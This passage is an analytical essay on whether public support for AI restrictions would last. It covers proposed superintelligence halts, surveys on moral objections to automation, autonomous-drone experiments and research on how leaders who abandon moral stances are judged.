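If one country halts alone, another might simply take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said early in 2026 that they would slow down if others did, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

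Supporters of a treaty reply that governments could check whether others were complying. Advanced training takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. The draft treaty would require groups of chips worth more than about $500,000 to be kept in monitored facilities. But algorithms are improving, so the computing needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years and fall under the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues therefore reluctantly propose restricting research too.

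Enforcing a halt could itself be dangerous. As a last resort, the draft treaty would let members sabotage or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, even in countries that have not signed it. Bostrom warns that a halt could drive research into secret military programmes or require a "strong control apparatus" that makes the world more totalitarian. The treaty's drafters answer that a race would be worse, because it could put fewer than a dozen people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

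Bostrom also fears that a temporary halt would become permanent. Each time a launch date approached, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, and under a worldwide agreement nobody else could go ahead. The whaling moratorium shows that this can happen when a restriction continues by default and there is no measure of whether the condition for lifting it has been met. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, but it could not lift any restrictions unless the United States and China agreed.

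Campaigners can fairly reply that nobody yet knows enough about alignment to write a precise test, and that a premature one would be easy to game. They could still name a body to develop the test and require it to publish what evidence would change its position. If campaigners refused to do this, people who had signed up for a temporary halt would have good reason to think they had been misled.

### Grounds, judges and outcomes

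Most of these proposals are based on the danger that people will lose control of AI. The two that most resemble categorical rules, the red lines and the congressional ban, also draw much of their support from that danger. Religious and humanist objections to giving machines human authority have influenced the debate more than they have the proposals' texts.

The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months and demanded safety protocols. The 2025 statement requires scientific consensus and public support before its prohibition is lifted, and Scher and colleagues want years of success in alignment research first. The congressional ban on superintelligence sets no condition for lifting it.

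Only the draft treaty and the congressional bill make clear who would decide when to lift the restriction. The United States and China would decide together under the treaty, and Congress would have to repeal the ban under the bill. The 2025 statement requires consensus and public support, but nobody has the authority to declare that either has been reached.

None of the proposed halts has taken effect. Developers ignored the 2023 letter because they were competing with one another, and governments have not forced them to stop. The congressional bill was unlikely from the start to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

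The Future of Life Institute still cites loss of control as its main reason for a restriction, but it now calls for an open-ended prohibition instead of a short pause, with public support as an explicit condition for lifting it. Sanders proposed a conditional halt on data centers in March 2026 and a permanent ban on superintelligence in September, citing the same dangers both times.

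## Surveys: would opponents of AI accept it if it worked?

Campaigners against superintelligence have promised to keep their prohibition in place until the public supports lifting it. Whether the public will ever support that depends partly on why people object to AI. Two large American studies of this question seem to have produced opposite results. In one, support for giving people's jobs to AI nearly doubled when respondents imagined that AI did the work better. In the other, most opponents of particular uses of AI said that no benefit would change their view.

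### Which jobs people would give to AI

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person read descriptions of ten occupations and rated their support for letting AI take over the main tasks, first with its current abilities and then if it outperformed people at a much lower cost. Automation had majority support in 30% of the occupations (about 282) with current AI and in 58% (about 548) with the better, cheaper AI.

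These are percentages of occupations, not of people. Suppose 45% of the public would let today's AI replace tax preparers, and 55% would if it did the job better. Tax preparation would then count as an occupation with majority support, although only one person in ten had changed their mind. The results for single occupations are uncertain because each received only about 25 ratings. If 45% of the public supported automating a job, a random sample of 25 people would still have a majority in favour about 31% of the time.

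The researchers measured moral objections separately. Participants responded to seven statements about each occupation. One was that the job should stay "off-limits to machines" however much AI improved, and another was that they would feel betrayed to learn that AI was doing it. The average answer gave a repugnance score from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), an occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its score was above 4.

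About 12% of the occupations, or 113, met this standard. Clergy scored highest, at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. File clerks scored lowest, at 2.17. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes caregiving, emotional labour and spiritual leadership as common features of the protected jobs. Athletes also scored 5.52, but probably because people want to watch humans compete, even though machines can already outrun them.

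Even with the better AI, about 42% of occupations lacked majority support, far more than the 12% that people found repugnant to automate. People were ambivalent about jobs such as baker and nuclear reactor operator, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). Some respondents may not have believed that AI could run a reactor safely, whatever the survey asked them to imagine. Others may have worried about bakers losing their jobs. That worry is not categorical, but better and cheaper AI would make it worse.

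Asking about whole occupations is also a crude way to measure moral objections. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals how they used generative AI, and found that people drew lines between tasks within the same job. One academic would use it to find the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Similarly, someone who wants to keep AI out of the clergy might let it write the parish newsletter.

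### Opponents who say that benefits would not matter

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues first analysed 69,890 American headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as those about genetically modified food and vaccines. Moral language in the AI headlines surged after the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT.

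They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents showed consequence insensitivity, meaning they said that no benefit or proof of safety would change their opposition. Most also said that allowing a little of the practice was as wrong as allowing a lot, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses covered: AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI.

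People who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others too. The researchers concluded that people first have a general moral feeling about AI and then find reasons for it. As further evidence, they found that those who moralised AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. Lean raised the same possibility about people who accuse synthetic biologists of playing God.

Each finding has another explanation. Someone who distrusts the companies that make AI would oppose its use in art, law and companionship alike, for a reason that better regulation might address. People who give practical reasons may mean them, in which case the survey's tick-box statements overstated how fixed their views were.

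### How both studies can be right

Suppose 20% of people oppose a use of AI and 60% of those opponents say nothing would change their minds. That group is most of the opponents but only 12% of the public. (Friis and Riley's 12% is a share of occupations.) Across the range of opposition that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found, the same 60% would be about 4% of the public for the least opposed use and 26% for the most opposed.

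A minority of this size would hardly affect Friis and Riley's results. If 40% of people supported automating a job today, another 48% would support it once AI performed better, and 12% would never support it, then better AI would raise support to 88%. The job would count as one where resistance fades as performance improves, even though 12% of people still thought automating it was wrong.

The two studies also asked about different things. Most of Friis and Riley's 940 occupations involve ordinary work that few people consider sacred, such as filing or planning bus routes. The other study asked about uses such as art, companionship and law, which are much closer to the jobs that Friis and Riley's respondents wanted to protect, including artists, therapists and administrative law judges. The studies roughly agree on these uses.

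The wording differed as well. Friis and Riley described one improvement and asked for a new rating, whereas the moralization study asked people whether any circumstances would change their minds. It also asked about prohibition, which is a stronger step than withholding support, since a person could dislike robot therapists without wanting to make them illegal.

Most people's views of AI probably combine both kinds of objection. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant rated the acceptability of 12 of them and marked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. Together, these five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, and each contributed. Engineers can reduce risk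 and legislators can restore accountability, but improving the software would not make a dishonest use of AI honest.

The 91.4% figure describes averages. Differences between the uses explained only about 37% of the variation in individual ratings, so people disagreed considerably about the same use.

### What "no matter how great the benefits" measures

The statement used to identify unmovable opponents of AI was used earlier in research on genetically modified food, where psychologists have argued about it since 2016. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) asked Americans whether the genetic engineering of plants and animals "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) opposed the practice. Of those opponents, 366 (71%) agreed with the statement, so almost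 half the sample counted as absolute opponents.

These absolute opponents felt more disgust than other opponents when they imagined someone eating a genetically modified tomato. The researchers concluded that many opponents were insensitive to evidence and that arguments about risks and benefits would not influence them.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. Among the supposed absolutists, belief that the food was risky predicted support for legal restrictions far better than disgust did. This belief even predicted support slightly better among them than among other opponents. Gray and Schein pointed out that nearly everyone would ban child prostitution, however great its benefits, because it harms children. Agreeing with the statement therefore doesn't show that someone's objection is unrelated to harm.

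Scott and colleagues rejected this criticism, and the correlation does not show who is right. A person may want to ban the food because they think it is dangerous, or may think it is dangerous because it disgusts them.

*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies in which Royzman and colleagues tested this more directly, by checking whether people who had agreed with the statement understood it. Most either misunderstood it or could not give a valid answer, for instance because they could not imagine the food being safe. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it, absolute opposition fell to nearly zero. Most opponents were willing to welcome genetically modified food once the researchers helped them imagine a world where it was safe and useful.

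This is strong evidence that the original figure was too high, but the screening may have made the new one too low. A person who thinks genetic engineering is wrong may reject a story in which it turns out well, so removing everyone who does could also remove some sincere absolutists.

The original researchers have since repeated their survey in three countries. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) found that 81% of American opponents, 87% of German ones and 93% of French ones said they would prohibit the food regardless of its risks and benefits. These people were less willing than other opponents to eat it and more willing to campaign against it, so their answers were evidently not random. But someone convinced that the food causes cancer would also refuse to eat it, campaign against it and think it wrong even in a country where everyone else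 approved. The survey shows that these opponents feel strongly, but it doesn't establish that their objection is categorical.

Ignoring consequences is also different from ignoring evidence, as the blog post *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence* (2016) argued. A man who believes that modified maize is poisonous and dismisses every study that finds it safe cares only about consequences, so he has a readiness objection, but no laboratory result will satisfy him. A woman who thinks genetic engineering is wrong in principle might accept all those studies and be persuaded instead by a conversation about ethics. Inbar, Scott and Rozin's 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, reported that moral opposition does respond to moral counterarguments.

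Since Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured consequence insensitivity in a similar way, their results probably overstate how many people would never accept AI. If two thirds of the unmovable 12% in the earlier example had misunderstood the question, only 4% of the public would remain in that group.

### Superintelligence and autonomous weapons

Polls on particular restrictions often fail to separate readiness objections from categorical ones. The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that 64% of the 2,000 American adults it polled thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe with people who never would. If 50% wanted to wait and 14% wanted a permanent ban, proof of safety would leave 14% opposed, but if those shares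 were reversed, it would leave 50% opposed.

In a survey of 28 countries at the end of 2020, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the polling firm Ipsos found that 61% of people opposed autonomous weapons. When asked why, 66% of the opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53% said that the weapons would be unaccountable. About 40% of all respondents therefore gave the moral reason. This seems to support Rosert and Sauer's view that most opposition is visceral. But respondents could choose more than one reason, and Ipsos did not ask whether those who chose the moral one would still object if the weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

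The nine-country survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* suggests that the moral objection is also narrow. In January 2026, 9,000 people rated six military uses of AI, from software that advises on non-lethal decisions to weapons that kill without human control. Support was lower for lethal uses and for more autonomous systems. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. People who rejected such killing on principle were less likely to support that use, but this principle was not broadly associated with views on military AI as a whole. The best predictor of overall support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy.

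People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The paper suggests that they may consider it a strategic necessity, just as someone who fears a powerful weapon might want their own army to have it before a rival does. Campaigners who stress the dangers of AI may therefore persuade some people to support an arms race.

### Whether people act on their answers

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* also measured behavior. The researchers recruited survey participants again, 75 and 573 days later, for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. AI use was 42% lower for each standard deviation higher a participant had scored on moralization in the survey. The scores evidently measured something lasting that people would give up a benefit for.

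However, a person can refuse to use AI without supporting a ban on it, just as many vegetarians would not make meat illegal. The grading task also did not test whether participants would still refuse AI when using it might save lives. A person with a mixed objection could turn down a small benefit every time but accept a large one.

Surveys also give every respondent equal weight, but people do not have equal influence in politics. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, one of the study's researchers, stresses that people who moralise AI are a minority "despite how loud they are". If the unmovable opponents of AI resemble those of genetically modified food, they will also be the most willing to campaign. A committed 12% could keep a restriction in place against a majority that mildly prefers to lift it, especially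 if the restriction continues by default.

Opinions about imagined technology may change when the technology arrives. Riley warns that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening", because more will be at stake. An accountant who was happy in theory for AI to replace accountants might feel differently after losing her job to it. Riley's survey did not ask respondents about automating their own jobs. AI has improved a great deal since 2025, so repeating the survey could show whether support has risen as people predicted.

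Experience could also soften objections that now sound absolute. Parents who say that no machine should ever look after a child might reconsider after their neighbours had used one safely for years. Conversely, people who had said they would accept superintelligence once experts proved it safe might stop believing any such proof after a serious accident with a system that experts had approved.

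## Experiments: changing the facts and reversing a stance

In an experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of the same story and compare the answers, whereas a survey relies on people to predict what would change their minds. Because the versions are assigned at random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the story. Experiments of this kind have found that many Americans who prefer a human-piloted drone switch to an autonomous one if it kills fewer civilians by mistake. Others have found that people see leaders who abandon a moral position as hypocrites.

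### A safer autonomous drone

For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults in June 2022 to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village. He can use a drone whose human pilot picks the target or one whose software picks it. Participants said which he should use, and those who answered "neither" then had to choose one.

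The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. The control group read only that a strike might kill civilians by mistake. A second group also read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. A third read all of this and a promise that the military would hold officers accountable for unlawful deaths. The last two groups read that the piloted drone was more likely to make such mistakes, by a modest margin in one group and a large one in the other.

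Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. The paper compares the groups using odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of making a choice by another's. The odds are the share of people who make the choice divided by the share who don't, so the control group's odds were 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. With equal risk the odds doubled to about 0.15, which means about 13% chose the autonomous drone. The other shares in the table are also calculated from the odds ratios.

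| Stated risk of hitting civilians | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | – | 7% |
| Equal | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 (not significant) | about 66% |

The share of people who chose the autonomous drone rose from 13% to 61%. That is a little under five times as many, so the odds ratio of 10 does not mean a tenfold increase in the number of people who chose it.

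The doubling from 7% to 13% is uncertain, because it was no longer significant when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population or left out people who misremembered the stated risk. The jump to 61% is much too large to be chance. The rise from 61% to 66% could be chance, but the groups, of about 200 people each, were too small to rule out a rise of as much as 14 percentage points.

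Part of the initial aversion was a readiness objection. Another 300 Americans, who read the control group's story, guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of hitting the wrong people and the piloted one 37%. But perceived risk doesn't explain all of the aversion, because about 87% of people who read that the risks were equal still chose the piloted drone. Most people evidently want a human to make the decision when that adds no risk. About half the sample accepted the autonomous drone for a modest gain in safety, so they had a preference for human control, not a categorical objection to autonomy.

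About a third still chose the piloted drone when it was much more likely to kill civilians. Some of them may believe that a machine must never decide to kill. One participant in the control group wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Others may not have believed the figures, so their objection could still be about readiness. The researchers checked only whether people remembered the figures.

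The promise to hold officers accountable made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose the drone.

### Measuring concern for dignity

A month after the experiment, the researchers questioned 836 of the participants again to test the argument that killing by machine violates human dignity. Participants rated how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignified treatment, that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and that executing prisoners by machine would violate their dignity more seriously than existing methods do. Each participant's score for dignity concern was the average of the three ratings.

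People with higher scores were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. However, the link was not significant among those who had read that the autonomous drone was safer, so people who cared about dignity seem to have set that concern aside when civilians' lives were at stake.

This is weaker evidence than the results on risk, because nobody can randomly assign people a concern for dignity. The score also mixes different motives, since a pacifist and a prison reformer might both want terrorists treated with dignity without having any view about machines. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of dying, but 41% thought that death by computer program was less ethical. Some people may therefore object on moral grounds without citing dignity.

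*Algorithmic Aversion?* concludes that public support for restrictions may not last if autonomous weapons become better than people at identifying targets. It advises campaigners to combine arguments about accidents with arguments about immorality, whereas Rosert and Sauer would put dignity first. The experiment supports caution about relying on dignity, but it tested neither strategy. Participants chose a weapon for a strike that was already planned. Someone could pick the safer drone for that strike and still want a treaty against autonomous weapons because such weapons might make wars more common.

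### Does an experiment measure the public conscience?

Researchers had already argued about whether such experiments measure moral opinion. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that about 55% opposed autonomous weapons. Campaigners cited this kind of opposition as evidence that the weapons violate the "dictates of public conscience", a phrase from the laws of war.

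In 2016 Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, published an experiment that asked a similar question but gave some participants extra information. Among those who didn't get it, 48% opposed developing the weapons and 38% supported doing so. Support rose when participants read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

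Carpenter objected that Horowitz had asked people to "turn their consciences off" and think only about military need. She argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, not what they find useful. She preferred to ask people for their opinion and let them explain it in their own words. Horowitz had also included no scenario in which the weapons performed worse than others.

Horowitz replied that he had left this out because Carpenter's survey had already shown opposition, and he wanted to know how firm it was. He also argued that most people have no settled views on autonomous weapons, so their opinions will depend on how politicians and campaigners present the issue. Even an open question can mislead, since a pacifist who opposes all weapons will say she opposes autonomous ones.

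Carpenter is right that military usefulness is a poor test of conscience. The drone experiment largely avoids this problem because it varied the danger to civilians, which is a moral consideration. Horowitz's method is more useful for predicting how long a restriction will last, because if the weapons become accurate, governments that want them will tell the public.

The drone result also seems to hold outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (*Mind over Metal*, 2026). According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries, though Chinese participants were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made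 no significant difference, so the first study's result probably did not depend on its use of Boko Haram as the enemy.

A rival's progress may also weaken support for a restriction, even if the technology is no safer. In a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 Americans, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53% did if another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The poll did not randomly assign people to different questions, and "AI-enabled" covers far more than autonomous weapons.

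### Protected values

Psychologists call a value protected if people say they would not trade it for any benefit. This is close to the consequence insensitivity that surveys of AI's opponents measured. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) tested how firmly people hold such values by asking them to think of cases in which the benefits would be great enough to justify the forbidden act. People then became less likely to call the value absolute. They were also more willing to override it when the harm was small or unlikely compared with the benefit.

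For example, a man might say that nobody should ever destroy rainforest, then agree that a village could cut down one tree to build a clinic. His objection was mixed all along, but he had never thought about where its threshold was. His exception would not help a logging company, because he might still reject every case the company cares about. An objection that isn't absolute can therefore still be firm enough to support a restriction for decades.

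People also state more absolute rules in public than they hold in private. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, asked 154 people in a university laboratory about lying. 10% privately believed that lying is never acceptable, but 29% would say so if they wanted to win the public's trust. If people treat restrictions on technology the same way, some who say publicly that machines must never kill would privately accept exceptions.

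### Moral and practical arguments

A moral argument may make its audience less willing to compromise, even if the person who made it is willing to. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues tested this in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022), using arguments against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms in three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults. Some participants read a moral argument against the technology, some read a practical one, and a control group read neither.

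Both kinds of argument persuaded people to oppose the technologies. The moral argument also made people see their opposition as a matter of right and wrong, and made them less willing to compromise. The practical argument made the issue seem less moral. Exploratory analyses suggested that anger and disgust might explain the first effect, and attention to financial cost the second.

Campaigners therefore face a trade-off. If they argue that facial recognition makes too many mistakes, they may win support for a ban but encourage supporters to treat the ban as a practical question, which better software could settle. If they argue that facial recognition violates people's rights, supporters may oppose it longer but may also reject a reasonable compromise, such as allowing searches for missing children with a judge's approval.

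These experiments measured attitudes soon after people read a short text. They did not test whether the effect lasts for years, or whether people who read the moral argument would resist later evidence that the technology had improved. Supporters of a real restriction will hear both kinds of argument, often from the same campaigner.

### The cost of abandoning a moral stance

Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt published 15 studies in 2017 on leaders who change their minds. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one in which nearly 800 participants read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The politician gave either a moral reason, such as justice, or a practical one, such as cost. Participants rated the politician before and after learning that he or she had switched sides.

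Politicians who had started with a moral reason looked more hypocritical after switching than those who had started with a practical one. Even participants who agreed with the new position saw them as hypocrites, though slightly less so. They still looked more hypocritical when they explained the change in terms of the same moral value. For example, one politician had supported the death penalty as a matter of justice, then opposed it because justice means never risking the execution of an innocent person.

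Nearly 6,000 people took part in the 15 studies. Fritz reports in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that the difference in hypocrisy was statistically significant in 11 of them and in the predicted direction in all 15. If there were no real effect, the chance of all 15 going that way would be 1 in 32,768. But Fradera describes the effect as modest, and the evidence of practical harm to the leaders is less consistent. They looked significantly less effective in only 5 of the 15 studies, and lost significant support in 3 of the 5 that measured it.

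The researchers found one partial exception, when a leader explained that a personal experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, had caused the change. Participants still saw the leader as hypocritical, but also as more courageous. Adams, writing for the University of Utah, where Kreps worked, adds that citing circumstances beyond the leader's control also helped, but less.

When someone reverses a stance, how certain they seemed may matter as much as whether the issue was a moral one. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) describes experiments by Jacob Teeny and two colleagues in which a man who had strongly advocated chocolate ice cream served vanilla at a party. Participants judged him more hypocritical than a man who had only mildly preferred chocolate, even though the issue was not moral. Moral reversals seem to look bad partly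 because they are unexpected. When participants read about a culture whose moral beliefs changed all the time, they judged a member who broke a stated belief less harshly.

This suggests that a readiness objection with a clear exit condition should be the easiest kind to give up without looking hypocritical. If a company promises not to sell a product until it passes a specified test, it has told everyone in advance when its policy will change. But a company that insists its product will be unsafe for decades, and then sells it two years later, may look hypocritical even though it never mentioned a principle.

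### Why leaders still declare absolutes

Huppert and colleagues found that admitting from the start that a principle has exceptions can hurt leaders more than abandoning a principle they had presented as absolute. In six studies with 3,545 participants, they compared people who said that lying is never acceptable with people who said that it sometimes is, all of whom then lied.

In one study, 564 Americans rated how likely they were to vote for a political candidate, on a scale from 1 to 7. At first, the candidate who condemned all lying scored 4.80, the one who allowed exceptions scored 2.41, and one who had not mentioned lying scored 4.72. When the researchers revealed that the candidate had lied about his campaign funding, the scores fell to 3.05, 1.86 and 3.24 respectively. The absolutist lost the most and looked the most hypocritical, but he still scored well above the candidate who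 had openly allowed exceptions.

Across ten studies, participants rated absolutists as more moral than flexible people by 0.30 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.48. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of an absolutist would be higher than one of a flexible person about 58% of the time. Participants seemed to treat an absolute statement as a sign of how someone would behave in the future, even after seeing that person break it.

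The preference for absolutes had limits. People who said that lying is "rarely" acceptable avoided most of the penalty for flexibility. In the study quoted above, saying nothing worked about as well as condemning all lies. The lies were fairly minor, and most people expect everyone to lie occasionally. People may be less forgiving of a company that promises never to build a weapon and then builds one, because that promise is easy to keep.

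The findings on hypocrisy are compatible because the two teams compared different things. Kreps and her colleagues compared leaders who gave up a moral position with leaders who gave up a practical one. Huppert and her colleagues compared people who broke an absolute rule with people who followed a flexible one, and the rule-breakers never said they had changed their minds. Together, the results suggest that leaders have an unfortunate incentive to declare an absolute principle and, if it becomes inconvenient, to break it quietly instead of openly revising it.

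### From imaginary leaders to AI companies

The reversal findings probably apply to AI companies to some extent. Kreps and her colleagues also tested scenarios about business leaders, including a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system, and found the same effect. If the effect holds for AI, Anthropic would look more hypocritical for allowing mass domestic surveillance than for allowing autonomous weapons after they had become reliable.

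But looking hypocritical may not hurt a company much. Participants in these studies only rated strangers, and had nothing to lose by rating them badly. A customer who depends on an AI model may think its developer hypocritical and still keep paying. Companies that dropped their military pledges also gained access to large government contracts, which could outweigh a modest loss of reputation.

Governments can often avoid the penalty by changing leaders, because a new president who lifts a predecessor's ban has not contradicted himself. But voters do seem to notice when a political party changes its principles. Fritz cites research by Margit Tavits on 23 democracies over 40 years, which found that voters punished parties for shifting on matters of principle but not for shifting on practical matters such as economic policy. This is useful support from real elections, though parties choose when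 to shift, so the comparison is not randomised.

Fritz also argues that short written stories leave out what people normally use to judge sincerity, such as a leader's tone of voice and behaviour over time. If a company claimed to have changed its mind about military work, the public could watch whether it also accepted outside inspections or turned down profitable contracts. Such evidence might reduce the penalty, or increase it if it suggested that money was the real reason for the change.

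### An experiment on lifting an AI limit

A direct test would follow the same people from the announcement of a limit to its end. Participants would first read that an AI company refuses to supply software for autonomous weapons. Half would read that the company refuses because the weapons make too many mistakes, and that it will reconsider once independent testers find that the weapons kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. The other half would read that it refuses because a machine must never decide to kill a person.

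Several weeks later, half of each group would learn that the weapons had passed the independent test, and half that they had failed. The company would then lift the limit, keep it for the original reason, or keep it for a new reason. The two grounds, two test results and three decisions make 12 groups.

Participants would say whether they supported the decision and whether they trusted the company. The researchers should also measure behaviour, for example by letting participants give part of their payment to a campaign for or against the limit. A later question could test whether people believed the company's next safety warning. This would show whether a company loses credibility when it keeps a limit by changing the grounds for it.

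If the stated ground matters, passing the test should reduce support for the limit much more among people who read the readiness objection than among those who read the categorical one. Lifting the limit after a pass should also damage trust less in the readiness group. If support fell equally in both groups, the stated ground would have had little effect on whether people kept supporting the limit.

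To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or about 4,700 in all. But the main question is whether passing the test has a larger effect under one ground than under the other. Answering it requires comparing two differences, which doubles the number needed to about 9,400 if the researchers analyze each of the company's decisions separately. They would also have to recruit extra people at the start, since some would not return for the second part.
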